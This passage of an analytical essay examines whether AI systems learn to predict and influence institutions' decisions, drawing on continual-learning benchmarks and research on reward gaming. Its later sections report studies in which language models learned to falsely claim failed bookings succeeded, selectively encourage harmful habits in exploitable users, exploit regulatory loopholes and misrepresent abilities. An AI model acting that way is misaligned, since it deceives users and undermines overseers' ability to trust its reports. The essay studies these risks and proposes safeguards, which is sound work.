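A system can have a large gain and still perform badly, so gain needs to be read alongside the reward. In one of the benchmark's tasks, a version of Claude Sonnet 4.6 that kept notes had the largest gain of the 12 systems and the lowest total score. Its notes had improved its performance, but it started very low and still did badly. Gain also doesn't show what a system learned. A vessel designer that got better at stress calculations would have a positive gain even if it had learned nothing about the board.

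### CL-Bench

The benchmark (CL-Bench) appeared in June 2026. Its six task sequences contain 301 problems: fixing bugs in two code repositories, mapping radio transmitters, estimating survival from studies of an invented disease, querying a database, playing poker and forecasting furniture sales. Each sequence has a hidden structure, such as an opponent's betting habits, that a system can discover only by working through the problems.

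In the database task, a system answers 40 questions about Amazon products and reviews. The column names are cryptic, and prices are in cents for electronics but in dollars for other products. The system can run up to 15 exploratory queries per question, and a correct answer scores higher if it took fewer queries. A system that remembers where the data is should need fewer queries on later questions. After question 20, a migration changes some tables and columns, so part of what the system has learned becomes wrong.

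Asawa and colleagues compared several ways of carrying experience forward. The simplest keeps the whole history in the model's input ("full context"). With a notepad, the model rewrites its own notes. Mem0 extracts memories automatically and retrieves the ten most relevant, and ACE maintains a playbook of lessons. Claude Code compresses its history when it gets too long. These are nine of the 12 results, with 95% confidence intervals:

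| Method | Model | Normalized gain | Cost of a full run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full context | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4% ± 3.6 | $30 |
| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.9% ± 5.7 | $39 |
| Mem0 | GPT-5.4 | 20.2% ± 5.9 | $18 |
| Full context | GPT-5.4 | 20.1% ± 9.1 | $18 |
| Notepad | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.2% ± 3.4 | $32 |
| Notepad | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 9.4% ± 3.0 | $13 |
| ACE | GPT-5.4 | 8.6% ± 2.5 | $63 |
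| Notepad | GPT-5.4 | 7.8% ± 3.0 | $14 |
| Full context | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.2% ± 3.8 | $15 |

The best system achieved only about a quarter of the improvement open to it. Asawa and colleagues conclude that full context beats dedicated memory systems, and the top result supports this, but comparisons within a single model are more mixed. With GPT-5.4, Mem0 gained as much as full context, and with Gemini 3.1 Pro the notepad gained slightly more. Full context also has an advantage in a test this short, because a few dozen problems mostly fit in a model's input, while years of submissions might not.

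Gains differed widely between tasks. On the database task, Claude Code averaged 0.55 with its history and 0.21 without, a normalized gain of 44%. Of the six tasks, poker is the most like learning an institution's decision rule, because each opponent follows a fixed policy that the system can infer from the opponent's bets. One type of opponent, for example, calls every bet. The largest gain in poker over 120 hands was only about 7% of what was possible, and five of the 12 systems did worse with their experience than without it. These figures are rough because the researchers ran each stateless baseline only once.

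Systems often formed a wrong belief early and kept it despite feedback that their answers were wrong. According to Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench* (2026), Asawa suggested in an August 2026 talk, as an intuition rather than a finding, that a model may be confident in what it has already written down, which makes the notes harder to revise.

Systems also made the opposite mistake. One agent decided that it had overestimated sales of a bed frame in New York, so it forecast flat sales of about 228 a year. Its overall score then slipped from 0.945 to 0.936. In the next round, the agent forecast that sales would grow from 321 to 580 in five years. The score covered 75 forecasts and didn't show which was wrong.

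### Newer models

In late November 2026, the leaderboard for Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench* still listed the same 12 systems and included no models released since the summer. Its figures differ slightly from those in the paper, and it shows Claude Code level with full-context Sonnet 4.6 on gain.

Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* tests newer models on an obscure board game with 21 possible objectives. A model plays ten games, taking notes, and Epoch AI compares the better of its last two with the better of two games by a copy that had no practice. In July 2026, the difference was near zero or negative. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 had reached five more objectives with practice than without in one setting, and other leading models had reached two or three more.

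So learning from notes seems to have improved quickly, although Epoch AI changed the test several times in those months, which may explain part of the rise. An outside audit that summer found that agents left contradictions in their notes and filled them with irrelevant anecdotes. Anthropic's own experiments also suggest that newer models keep better notes. Lorica's *8 Ways to Make Agent Memory Earn Its Keep* (2026) reports that in one of them, an older model accumulated 413 memory files while a newer one kept ten and got much further.

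### Learning the work or learning the grader

*ContinualSkillBench* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 100 tasks in each of five fields: healthcare, law, mathematics, finance and office work. The tasks got progressively harder, so an agent's success rate could fall even if it learned a great deal. After each task, the agent saw the evaluator's feedback and could write or revise skills (written procedures). In a comparison run, the researchers erased the agent's history and skills before every task.

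Experience raised the average score in 14 of 15 combinations of model and field, by 0.078 overall. Guan and colleagues describe this as a 16.9% improvement. That percentage is relative to the score without experience, so it isn't comparable with CL-Bench's 25.4%. The gain is roughly 14% of the possible improvement.

Letting the agent write skills, in addition to keeping its past work and feedback, did not raise its average score. In three of the fields, GPT-5.3-Codex scored 0.466 without experience, 0.605 when it kept its past work and feedback, and 0.602 when it could also write skills. Skills helped with strict requirements and doubled the score on healthcare tasks that a program checked. But in all three fields, the agent did better without skills on open-ended answers, which a language model judged against a list of criteria.

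Guan and colleagues suggest that the skills may have fitted earlier grading criteria too closely. If they are right, the agents partly learned how the grader marks, and the experiment doesn't separate this from learning about law or finance.

### Learning from a bare verdict

Many institutions give less feedback than these graders do. In *Continual-ARC*, Lenton, Arif and Mahmood (2026) tested systems that are told only whether an answer is right. They work at Unify, a company that builds agents. Each puzzle has a hidden rule that turns one grid into another. Each of the 25 rules comes up eight times, with gaps in between and a new grid every time. Each wrong answer or worked example counts as one unit against a budget of 16, and failing the puzzle counts as all 16.

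The researchers measure how much experience reduces the share of its budget that a system uses. If a system uses 40% when they wipe its memory before every puzzle and 30% when they don't, experience has reduced its use by a quarter. After the 200 puzzles, they freeze the system and test it on new grids for the same rules and on 100 new rules.

Standard agent software learned little. On familiar rules, its memory saved nothing measurable with the small model Qwen3.5-9B and 25% with GLM-5.3 Flash. A much cruder program that stored every worked example and replayed it saved 37% and 44%, respectively. GLM had written down a rule for every puzzle, but the software loaded only six notes and chose them before it knew which puzzle was coming, so GLM received the right note on only 40 of 154 occasions.

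When Lenton and colleagues told the agent to write a small program for each rule, check it and reuse it, GLM's saving rose to 74%. The newer GPT-6 Luna saved nothing measurable in three different agent programs without guidance, but saved between 62% and 72% with the same guidance. A page of instructions may therefore be enough to change a poor result from standard software, so such a result is weak evidence that a model can't learn from verdicts.

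None of the memory-based agents saved a measurable amount on unfamiliar rules. Updating Qwen's weights saved 29%, but Qwen learned by imitating GLM, which had the expert guidance, and not from the verdicts. Attempts to train Qwen on its own rewards failed. Part of the improvement was skill with the agent software. Before training, Qwen solved 18 of the 100 unfamiliar puzzles in that software, compared with 31 in a simpler set-up. After training, it solved between 47 and 52.

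### A freight company's records

Pallet's *Memory-Bench* (2026) is the closest test to institutional decisions. Pallet sells AI agents to freight companies and built this benchmark to test its own product. In one type of task, the agent decides whether to resume processing an order that failed an automatic check or send it for manual entry. In another, the agent sends an email to one of 14 queues. Seven models made each decision twice from the same inputs, once with the customer's past records and once without.

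On the 44 tasks with a dependable human answer, accuracy rose from 22% to 62%, and every model gained 36 to 45 percentage points. This fits Drexler's point that some knowledge can't come from reasoning alone. For example, one task requires the code under which a customs broker files a familiar importer, and that code appears nowhere on the booking documents.

The result is weaker evidence that agents can learn such facts from decisions. Pallet's memories are written operating procedures, earlier agent runs, and cases where a person corrected the agent. The 62% figure combines all three, and at least two of them are human records. The test also measures how useful a finished record is, not whether an agent could have built one. The difference may be large, since PolicyBank's success rate fell by more than half when its developers gave verdicts without explanations.

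### What these tests leave out

All these experiments used general-purpose models, whose training already covered customs brokers, poker players and refunds. Continual-ARC comes closest to removing that advantage because its puzzles need almost no knowledge of the world, but they also don't involve any institution.

No real regulator took part in any of the experiments. PolicyBank and DC-Bench used simulated organizations, and the shop-running agents that dealt with real customers were not also run without memory for comparison.

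None of them lasted for years, either. CL-Bench's 120 poker hands equal the number of decisions a board would make in ten years at 12 a year, but the poker opponents didn't change in the ways a board can, through retirements, successors or reactions to an accident. Asawa said in his talk that no one yet knows how the methods would compare over hundreds or thousands of tasks. The researchers also tell the system when the database migrates, he said, but a board can change its mind without announcing it.

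### A test of the pressure-vessel case

A direct test would start with a model trained only on mechanics, metallurgy and welding. Experienced engineers would act as the review board and follow a rule that the experimenters had written down, so that the right answers were known. Four matched designers would work through the same 120 jobs:

- a restricted designer that keeps its designs and the board's decisions
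- a restricted designer that keeps its designs and calculations but not the decisions
- a restricted designer that keeps nothing
- a general-purpose model that keeps its designs and the decisions

The comparison includes a designer without the decisions because a record of past work can also improve the engineering. If the designer with the decisions does better than the one without them, the difference must come from the board's decisions. Each designer should run several times, because CL-Bench ran each baseline only once, which made some of its results hard to interpret.

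The experimenters would then freeze all four and ask them to predict the board's decision on 200 new designs. Every design should be mechanically sound, and the board's rule should pass exactly half, so that neither checking the mechanics nor always answering "approved" would help. With 200 designs, the difference between 70% and 80% accuracy is a little over two standard errors.

In half the runs, the board would raise its minimum wall thickness from 9 to 10 millimetres after 60 decisions, without announcing it. The experimenters would count how many decisions each designer needed before its designs passed again. The runs without a change would show whether a designer abandons good rules after an unlucky refusal.

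Further questions would cover the four levels of institutional knowledge:

| Level | Example question |
|---|---|
| Outcomes | Which of these two vessels will come back? |
| Procedure | Will a minor revision take nearer 10 days or 30? |
| Priorities | Will a vessel in the new supplier's plate pass if it has full test certificates? |
| Influence | Which of two changes to the paperwork would get this refused vessel approved? |

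The designer would answer without sending anything to the board, so it couldn't test its answers. With 20 two-choice questions at each level, a guessing designer would get 15 or more right only about 2% of the time.

To help show what the designer had learned, the experimenters would ask for one more vessel, this time going straight to a laboratory burst test with no review. A designer that had learned about the board should go back to the 7.2 millimetres that the mechanics require, while one that had only lowered its figure for the strength of steel would still specify 9 millimetres.

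If the restricted designer given the decisions clearly beat the one without them on priorities and influence, recovered from the unannounced change, and drew a thinner wall for the laboratory, that would strongly support the worry that a restricted system will learn about institutions anyway. Success on outcomes alone would be much weaker evidence, because a false value for steel could produce it.

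The strongest evidence against the worry would be a restricted designer that learned nothing from the decisions while the general-purpose model learned a lot from the same record. That would mean the information was available and the restriction kept the designer from using it. Even so, the experimenters should repeat the test with better instructions for keeping notes, because such instructions greatly changed the results in Continual-ARC. If neither system learned anything, the test would provide little evidence about restriction, since 120 decisions might have been too few.

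## From predicting decisions to influencing them

A system that designs vessels could do well at every level of such a test and still do only good. If the board wants 9-millimetre walls on truck-mounted tanks because thinner ones crack, a system that learns this will design better tanks, and the board will send back fewer drawings. Problems arise when the system learns what the board fails to notice. Suppose the members check wall thickness carefully but never ask how the welders will attach the nozzles. A cheap weld then passes as often as a good one, and the money it saves can pay for the thick wall the board wants.

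These two lessons look the same in a record of decisions, because the thick wall and the cheap weld both appear in designs that pass. One way to tell them apart is to ask whether the board would still approve the design if it knew everything about the design. It would approve the wall, but probably not the weld. A system that sees only the board's verdicts never learns the answer.

### When approval selects the worse design

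Suppose design A fails in service 1% of the time and design B fails 4% of the time, but the board approves A 70% of the time and B 90%. A system that learns only from approvals will come to choose B, even if it hides nothing and has no information that B is worse.

Suppose the system starts by submitting equal numbers of designs A and B, and each round of training makes a design more common in proportion to its approvals. The ratio of B to A grows by a factor of 9/7 per round, so after ten rounds B makes up over 92% of submissions. By then the failure rate has risen from 2.5% to 3.8%, even though the approval rate has risen from 80% to 88.5%, which looks like progress.

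The developers could count failures as well. If an approval earns 1 point and a later failure subtracts *c* points, and approved tanks fail at the rates above, A averages 0.7 − 0.007*c* points and B averages 0.9 − 0.036*c*. A scores higher only if *c* is above 6.9. Few people would object to a penalty of that size for a burst tank, but the penalty also has to reach the system. About 30 decisions on each design are enough to distinguish a 70% approval rate from a 90% one at two standard errors. Distinguishing a 1% failure rate from a 4% one takes about 215 tanks of each design, and the failures may come years later, so the system will learn the designs' approval rates long before their failure rates.

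Language-model agents have drifted in a similar way. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026), agents adapted to a payment rule by using fewer tokens and becoming less accurate. The experimenters had not told them the rule, specified a reward or given them any feedback.

### Applicants who adapt to a rule

Computer scientists have studied the institution's side of this problem under the name strategic classification. Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), in *Strategic Classification*, describe a game between a "Jury" and a "Contestant". Jury publishes a rule *f* that gives each applicant +1 (accept) or −1 (refuse). Contestant, who has features *x*, can change them to *y* at a cost *c*(*x*, *y*), and chooses *y* to maximize

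*f*(*y*) − *c*(*x*, *y*)

Contestant gains 2 by turning a refusal into an acceptance, so it makes a change only if the change costs less than 2. Jury wants its verdicts to be right about the applicants as they were before any changes.

Suppose that, before any padding, stress reports for sound tanks are at least 20 pages long and those for unsound tanks are shorter. Each extra page costs the applicant 0.1. If the board accepts any report of 20 pages, an applicant with a one-page report will add 19 pages at a cost of 1.9 and pass. The board can fix this by requiring 39 pages. Applicants who started with 20 pages will still add the 19 they need, but those who started with 19 will give up because adding 20 would cost 2.0. The board's verdicts are all correct again, but many applicants with sound tanks now have to pad their reports.

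This works because the costs are what Hardt and colleagues call separable, which means that the cost of a change is the value of the end point minus the value of the starting point, or zero if that is negative. For such costs, they prove that Jury can use labelled examples to efficiently learn a rule almost as accurate as any rule could be. For costs in general, even getting close to the best rule is NP-hard, so no known method can do it quickly in every case. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) adds that even a locally optimal rule can't be found in polynomial time unless the problem classes P and PLS are the same, and most computer scientists think they are different.

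The applicant needs to know the rule and what each change would require, then choose the most worthwhile change. It doesn't have to lie to do this. Hardt and colleagues define gaming as methods that are "not dishonest or against the rules" but give an unintended advantage. In their game, the decision-maker, called Jury, publishes the rule, but they warn that keeping it secret is not a robust defence because outsiders can often learn it from the decisions.

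The model is limited by two assumptions. The first is that a change leaves the applicant's true quality the same, which is true of padding a report but not of thickening a wall. The second is that the board knows roughly what changes cost. If an AI system can write a page for 0.001 instead of 0.1, an applicant can add 1,999 pages and still benefit, and the board can no longer learn anything useful from a report's length.

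### Forecasts that change what they forecast

Strategic classification is a special case of performative prediction, where a model's predictions change the outcomes it is trying to predict. According to *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025), Perdomo and colleagues began this area of research. If a model with settings *θ* produces data with the distribution *D*(*θ*), its performative risk is its average error on the data that it brings about itself:

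PR(*θ*) = E[loss(*z*; *θ*)], with *z* drawn from *D*(*θ*)

Suppose the vessel designer forecasts how many days a review will take, and the firm sends the forecast to the board with the drawings. The board's secretary plans around it, so the review takes 10 days plus half the forecast. A forecast of 10 days leads to a 15-day review. The system retrains and forecasts 15, which leads to 17.5, and so on until the forecast settles at 20. At that point the forecast is exactly right, and more training won't change it. Perdomo and colleagues call such a point performatively stable.

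The main result gives conditions under which repeated retraining settles on a stable model. The error measure must be smooth and strongly convex, and the model's forecasts must not affect outcomes too strongly. If the secretary added 1.2 days for each day of the forecast, reviews would get longer with every round of training and never settle. The guarantee doesn't carry over directly to neural networks, whose training usually lacks the required convexity.

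This requires only that the system keep retraining on recent decisions. It doesn't need a plan or a concept of a board. Yet in the example its forecasts have doubled the wait from 10 days to 20, and an engineer who checked their accuracy would find nothing wrong.

Accuracy can also mislead. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* proves that a predictor can be well calibrated on outcomes it influences and still have the highest possible performative risk. Suppose the system gives every design a 50% chance of approval, and the board concludes that the designs are borderline and approves half of them. The forecasts are perfectly calibrated, but they don't help distinguish one design from another, and they have made the board's decisions worse.

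### Incentives that a developer's choices can reveal

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, showed that a system trained only to do well on its current task can still have a reason to change the people it will deal with later. They call a change that an algorithm causes in its own future inputs "auto-induced distributional shift". An incentive to cause such a shift is present if doing so would improve performance. The incentive is hidden if the system would not learn to act on it even with unlimited training, and revealed if it would.

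The researchers tested this with a version of the prisoner's dilemma that a program plays against its own previous move. Defecting gains half a point now and loses a full point in the next round. Training counted only the current round's score, so the program should always defect, and programs with plain training did. They then added population-based training, which runs many copies side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with duplicates of the best. With large populations, the programs often learned to cooperate, because copies that had cooperated in the previous round scored higher in the current one and survived.

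Selection between copies wasn't the only cause of cooperation. A common learning method called Q-learning, which also counted only the current round's reward, kept cooperating 80–90% of the time in three of five runs. If a program usually repeats its last move, the reward for earlier cooperation mostly arrives when it is cooperating again, so it can wrongly attribute that reward to its current move.

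Krueger and colleagues also built a toy news recommender in which articles change readers' interests and drive some readers away. Population-based training made the recommender accurate sooner, but it also sped up the changes in readers' interests and in the mix of readers. The researchers had built these effects into the simulation, so the result shows that a training method can strengthen them but does not show how strong they are in real news feeds. Rotating the programs between environments, so that none stays to benefit from its own influence, largely solved the problem in the simple tests but did not work well in the recommender.

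For a vessel designer, the "readers" would be customers. Suppose one version is slow with awkward jobs, and the customers who bring them go elsewhere. Its later work is then easier, so its approval rate rises. If the developers compare versions every quarter and keep the one with the best approval rate, they will favour this version, although nobody rewarded it for losing customers. The system doesn't need to foresee this, because the developers' comparison captures effects over a longer period than its training does.

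### Training on users' approval

These accounts show what could happen under their assumptions. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known early experiments on whether language models do learn to influence the people who judge them. The experiments started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta had already trained to be safe. The model talked to simulated users in four settings: therapy-like conversations, bookings, advice on risky choices and political questions. The settings had 28 variants and about 128,000 opening prompts.

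Another language model played the users and rated each reply from 1 to 10. The highest-rated sixteenth of conversations counted as thumbs-up and the lowest-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down. The researchers trained the model on these, collected new conversations with the updated model, and repeated this until ratings stopped rising.

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In the booking setting, the booking tool always failed, but users couldn't see this and tended to give poor ratings when the model admitted it. The model learned to say that the booking had gone through. This is similar to the case of the unnoticed weld, since the people giving the ratings couldn't see whether the task had been done.

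The model also learned which users to mislead. In the therapy setting, the researchers made only 2% of users likely to reward encouragement of harmful habits. The model learned to encourage those users and behaved properly with nearly everyone else. In that test, the users' profiles described them as gullible or independent. When the only clue was an arbitrary one, whether a user liked red or blue, the model learned the harmful behaviour even faster. When users' opening messages were identical and the model had to tell them apart during the conversation, it behaved harmfully with 75% of those who would reward it and 20% of the others.

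A designer might similarly learn a habit specific to one reviewer from just an office code on a form. Williams and colleagues point out that paid raters are harder to target because a model usually has no information about who will rate it. An institution that signs its decisions gives up some of that protection.

Attempts to prevent the behaviour had mixed results. Adding safety examples, even when they made up as much as 75% of the training data, reduced the harm only slightly but made the model look safer on standard tests. When another model filtered out harmful conversations before training, the booking assistant stopped lying about its success but started steering users away from booking at all.

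These experiments involved no real users, and some of the scenarios were artificial, as the researchers acknowledge. They got similar results with Google's Gemma 2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters. But when they trained over conversations of up to ten turns, the training became unstable and the harm was not much greater than with one or two turns. A system that learned to prepare an institution over months would need a much longer horizon than ten turns.

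### Markets and regulations

Later studies replaced individual users with audiences and rules. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small models to win over simulated customers, voters and social media users. For each product, candidate or news story, a model wrote two messages, 20 simulated people chose between them, and training reinforced the winner. Harmful content became more common in nine of ten combinations of model and type of harm, even though the researchers had instructed the models to stay truthful.

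The paper's headline figures make this effect sound larger than it was. For the sales task, the paper pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different training methods, and the 14% is a rise from 2.28% of messages to 2.60%. The other model's misrepresentation rate rose from 0.91% to 1.43% under one method while its sales hardly changed, so the false claims don't seem to have been what persuaded customers to buy. The largest rise was in social media disinformation, from 1.66% to 4.79% for one model, but the other model's rate fell. Human participants preferred the trained model's product descriptions 56.2% of the time, so at least part of the persuasive effect was real.

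*Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (Liu, Mou and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest evidence on institutions. The researchers built 72 simulated rule systems, 32 of which reconstructed real regulations as they stood before the authorities closed known loopholes. A language model read the rules and scoring criteria, proposed a strategy and received a reward based on the simulated outcome. Nobody told it to look for loopholes. After each round, the researchers added a rule against any loophole it had used.

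With weight updates, the model rediscovered 61.25% of the loopholes that authorities had later closed, but the same model without training found 53.75% when the researchers sampled it an equal number of times. The model therefore had most of this ability before it received any reward. It may also have read about some of these loopholes, since they were public. On rule systems set in invented worlds, the untrained model did better (60.6%, against 52.1% with training).

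Training seems to have mattered more for persistence. When a new rule closed one route, the trained model kept finding others, and some of its later strategies followed the new rules' wording but used the old mechanism. Multiplying the penalties by 20 delayed the first success but hardly reduced the total number of successes. When asked to criticize its own strategies, the model identified only 37% of the loopholes as exploitative. Liu and colleagues present their results as evidence of a mechanism, not a measure of real damage, and they didn't test closed frontier models.

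Agents in other simulations have behaved similarly without weight updates. In *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (2026), every seller agent planned to take advantage of the market's closing period, when it had little future business to lose from a bad reputation. The sellers ignored weaknesses that would have earned them little. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Ying and colleagues let agents rewrite their own instructions while bidding for contracts. The agents came to misrepresent their abilities and won more contracts by doing so.

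These studies differ in their tasks, judges and measures. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) concludes that such work supports the claim that systems share ways of failing, whether they change through their weights, their prompts or selection. It does not conclude that the work supports one law covering all these failures. None of these studies tested a domain-restricted system.

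### Why this knowledge might be dangerous

A drawing has no physical effect until somebody builds it, which takes a certifier's stamp, a budget, steel and welders. People can stop the project at each stage. A system that knows only mechanics depends on those people finding its work acceptable. One that has also learned which drawings pass, which orders clear without a senior signature and which documents settle a reviewer's doubts can get more of its designs built. It doesn't need a robot or control of a factory, because organizations do the building. According to this argument, knowledge of institutions turns a narrow system's technical ability into large effects on the world.

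One objection is that this knowledge applies only to the institution where the system learned it. Knowing a purchasing office's €10,000 limit is useless anywhere else, and the limit may be out of date as soon as the manager changes. That makes a copied or stolen system less dangerous. It protects the firm where the system works less, because the system has learned about the same board that approves the firm's tanks. Some institutions, such as a national certifier, are also large enough that knowledge of them is widely useful. Nobody appears to have measured how long such knowledge stays useful to an AI system in a real institution.

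A general skill at finding gaps would be more worrying than a collection of local facts, but the evidence that systems acquire such a skill is mixed. Calvano's pricing programs lost most of their advantage against new opponents, and the memory-based agents in Continual-ARC saved nothing measurable on unfamiliar rules. But when Liu and colleagues trained a model only on real regulations, its best version beat models trained directly on invented regulations by more than 15 percentage points. A model that Williams and colleagues trained to give bad advice also lied about bookings, which it had not been trained to do. The last two results came from weight updates. It is an open question whether a system trained on mechanics would apply anything it learned from one board to another.

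Knowing how a board decides doesn't give a system goals. This is only partly reassuring, because the two designs show that selection by approval moves a system towards B whether or not it has goals. But this only supports the conclusion that the system will drift towards whatever passes. The claim that it would use institutions to pursue some larger aim needs a further step, which none of these experiments tested in a narrow system. Even the reasoning that Williams's models wrote down is hard to interpret. The models nearly always justified harmful replies as good for the user, but the researchers caution that written reasoning may not reflect how a model reached its answer.

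The knowledge also gives the system no new ways to act. The vessel designer can still only send drawings and orders, and a firm can limit both. However, a higher success rate makes this existing channel more powerful. If approvals rise from 70 in 100 to 90, 20 more tanks go into service without anyone breaking a rule. This increases the system's influence, but by far less than the argument predicts. The OpenAI agents that METR investigated found a channel nobody had authorized, but they were not narrow engineering systems learning from a board's decisions.

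Most of what a system learns about institutions probably does improve compliance, as the objection says. Boards usually have reasons for what they ask, and a design with the right certificates and enough steel in the tank wall is both safer and quicker to review. At first, many of the system's refused designs will have plain faults, so raising the approval rate also makes the tanks safer. Once every design passes all the board's checks, the designs differ only in things the board doesn't check, and cost-cutting can then make the tanks worse without lowering the approval rate.

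The language models trained against a biased automated judge followed roughly this course. There seems to be no comparable measurement for an AI system and a real review board. Getting one from failure records alone would be slow, because a firm that puts 12 tanks of a design into service each year would need about 18 years to reach 215. Inspectors who cut open a random sample of approved tanks could find a bad weld much sooner, if they thought to check the welds.

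## Design choices that limit what accumulates

Inspectors who cut open approved tanks find a bad weld only after the system has learned to use it. Developers can act earlier by limiting what the system keeps from the board's decisions. The strictest design keeps nothing. Looser designs let the system improve with experience, and some let it keep what it knows about the board but restrict how that knowledge can affect its training.

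### Restarting after every task

Drexler proposed starting each task from the same saved state, or checkpoint. When the vessel designer finishes a job, the firm's software discards everything the designer saw and reloads the original version for the next job, so a refusal on one tank can't change how the system draws another. Drexler adds that this can also be good engineering practice, because a system with a fixed starting state behaves consistently and is easier to debug. Developers could go further and compress the trained specialist again into a version that can't learn at all.

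Restarts limit what an AI designer accumulates only if they happen often enough. If a job stays open until the certifier approves the vessel, the designer sees every refusal and could find a hidden minimum margin with seven well-chosen drafts. Restarting after every submission prevents this, but the designer then can't see why its last draft failed, so someone has to include the correction in the next request.

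The restart also has to cover everything the designer can read. If the restarted designer can open the firm's folder of old drawings, it can recover much of what the restart removed. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on AI agents that carry information between tasks, counts permissions, lists of open commitments and half-finished purchases as part of what persists, along with memories.

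Tests that compare matched copies of a system with and without experience give a rough idea of how much a restart loses. The best system in the benchmark by Asawa and colleagues achieved about a quarter of the improvement available to it, all of which would be lost in a restart. The figure probably overstates the loss for ordinary engineering, because the benchmark included only tasks with a hidden structure that general training couldn't supply, and domain experts checked that memory should help with each one. Restarting can help when a system has learned the wrong lessons, as several did at poker.

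Ding and colleagues think an agent that forgets everything is safe in a narrow sense but useless for long-running work. "Useless" seems too strong for a tank designer, since the mechanics are the same on every job. Forgetting would hurt the designer in its dealings with the board. If the board sent back 50 of the firm's 500 designs a year for the same thin wall, a designer that started fresh on each job would keep making that mistake 50 times a year.

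### Keeping only the finished work

Drexler also described a more relaxed policy, in which the system keeps compact versions of what it produced, such as theorems, digital circuits or new mechanical configurations, and discards the rest of its experience, including any letters and dates. A designer with such a library could reuse a good nozzle layout without any record of how the board received it.

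Whether the library contains the board's rule depends on how designs get into it. If the firm stores every design the board approves, and the board wants walls a quarter thicker than the mechanics require, every tank in the library will have the extra quarter. Leaving out the refused designs does little to keep a system from learning the rule. A system that takes the lowest approved margin as the board's minimum uses only approved designs, so it gets the same estimate from the library as from the full record.

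The library doesn't show whether a thin-walled design is missing because the board refused it or because nobody drew it. But a freshly restarted designer can calculate that 7.2 millimetres is enough for a given tank. If all of the several hundred stored tanks have thicker walls than the formula requires, something other than mechanics has kept thinner designs out.

Compression could make the rule more explicit. Drexler recommends storing designs as short general formulas, which take less space and apply to more cases. For a library of approved tanks, the shortest accurate formula for wall thickness would be *t* = 1.25*pr*/*S*, where the factor of 1.25 reflects the board's habit. An engineer could at least see that factor and ask where it came from.

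In Drexler's own architecture, one set of components generates designs, another tests them against physical constraints with help from simulations, and a curator stores those that meet standards of novelty and performance. Approval is not a criterion, so the library would include the 7.2-millimetre walls. This keeps the board's preference out of the library, provided nobody defines "performance" to include getting certified. However, the library keeps supplying designs that the board will send back, unless a person thickens the walls first.

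### Training without regard to consequences

A less strict design lets a system learn about institutions but never adjusts it according to the effects of its outputs. The AI safety organization LawZero is developing such a system, called the Scientist AI. In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026) describe the system's central component as an estimator that gives the probability of any statement put to it. They want its training to have a property they call consequence invariance, meaning that the estimator and every update to it must not depend on what anyone might want its predictions to cause. This rules out both reinforcement learning on approvals and planning that optimizes for future results.

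*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) sets out the rules in more detail. Each training run uses a fixed set of data. Developers may not reward a version for the effects of its predictions, or choose between versions by their accuracy in use. These rules would prevent the unintended selection that occurs when a firm compares its designers every quarter and keeps the one with the best approval rate.

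The Scientist AI could still learn about the board. Results that people observe later may enter the data for a future run as ordinary observations, so each new version could learn from every decision since the last one. Its treatment of text might even help it understand the board. Its training data would record that the board *wrote* that a stress report was incomplete, and the estimator would assess whether the report really was. An applicant has to make the same distinction when a stated reason may not be the real one.

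Consequence invariance removes the pressure towards designs that merely pass. In the earlier example, the board approves design B more often than design A, although B fails four times as often. The estimator could learn this, and its training would not favour B. But something else has to choose a design. If the surrounding software submits the design with the highest predicted chance of approval, it will pick B on the first day, without the ten rounds of drift. Bengio and colleagues include a guardrail that withholds an output if its predicted odds of harm are too far above those of giving no answer. That could stop B if the firm set the limit low enough and the estimated failure rates were accurate.

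Bengio and colleagues also argue formally that such training will rarely produce a dangerous predictor. They group possible predictors into bands by how far each one is from the training target. Let *R* be the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training, and *C* the most by which training can multiply that share. The probability of ending up with a dangerous predictor is then at most *C* × *R*. With invented figures of one in a billion for *R* and 1,000 for *C*, that probability would be at most one in a million. They argue that both quantities should be small but don't measure either. The argument also covers only harms that require large or coordinated errors, so it doesn't cover a weak nozzle weld that results from one honest mistake.

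### Forecasts and what would have happened

Consequence invariance is difficult to apply when people act on a forecast. In the earlier example, the board's secretary plans around the system's forecast, so a review takes 10 days plus half the forecast. An estimator that ignores its influence on the review will be wrong, but one that accounts for it may have an incentive to choose self-fulfilling forecasts.

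Fornasiere and colleagues would instead ask the estimator, during training, what would happen if it gave a particular answer, whether or not it would give that answer. For forecasts of 10, 16 and 20 days, it would predict reviews of 15, 18 and 20 days. Only the 20-day forecast matches the predicted review time, so the surrounding software can publish that one.

Some questions have more than one answer that would prove accurate if given. Suppose a design passes 90% of the time when the forecast is 90%, and 20% of the time when the forecast is 20%. Fornasiere and colleagues suggest choosing between such forecasts without considering the consequences, for example by taking the one that commits least about the future. Here that would presumably be 20%, which is closer to even odds. The firm would then get fewer approvals than with the 90% forecast, which is equally accurate. Bengio and colleagues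 leave such choices to explicit rules that people can audit.

Fornasiere and colleagues acknowledge that answering these what-if questions accurately is an open problem. A firm's records contain only the forecasts it sent. If those forecasts were all close to 20 days, no review followed a forecast of 10, so the estimator has to extrapolate. More records of the same kind won't help. The firm could fill the gap by sending some forecasts at random, but it would be misleading the secretary each time.

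### Rewarding only answers that nobody reads

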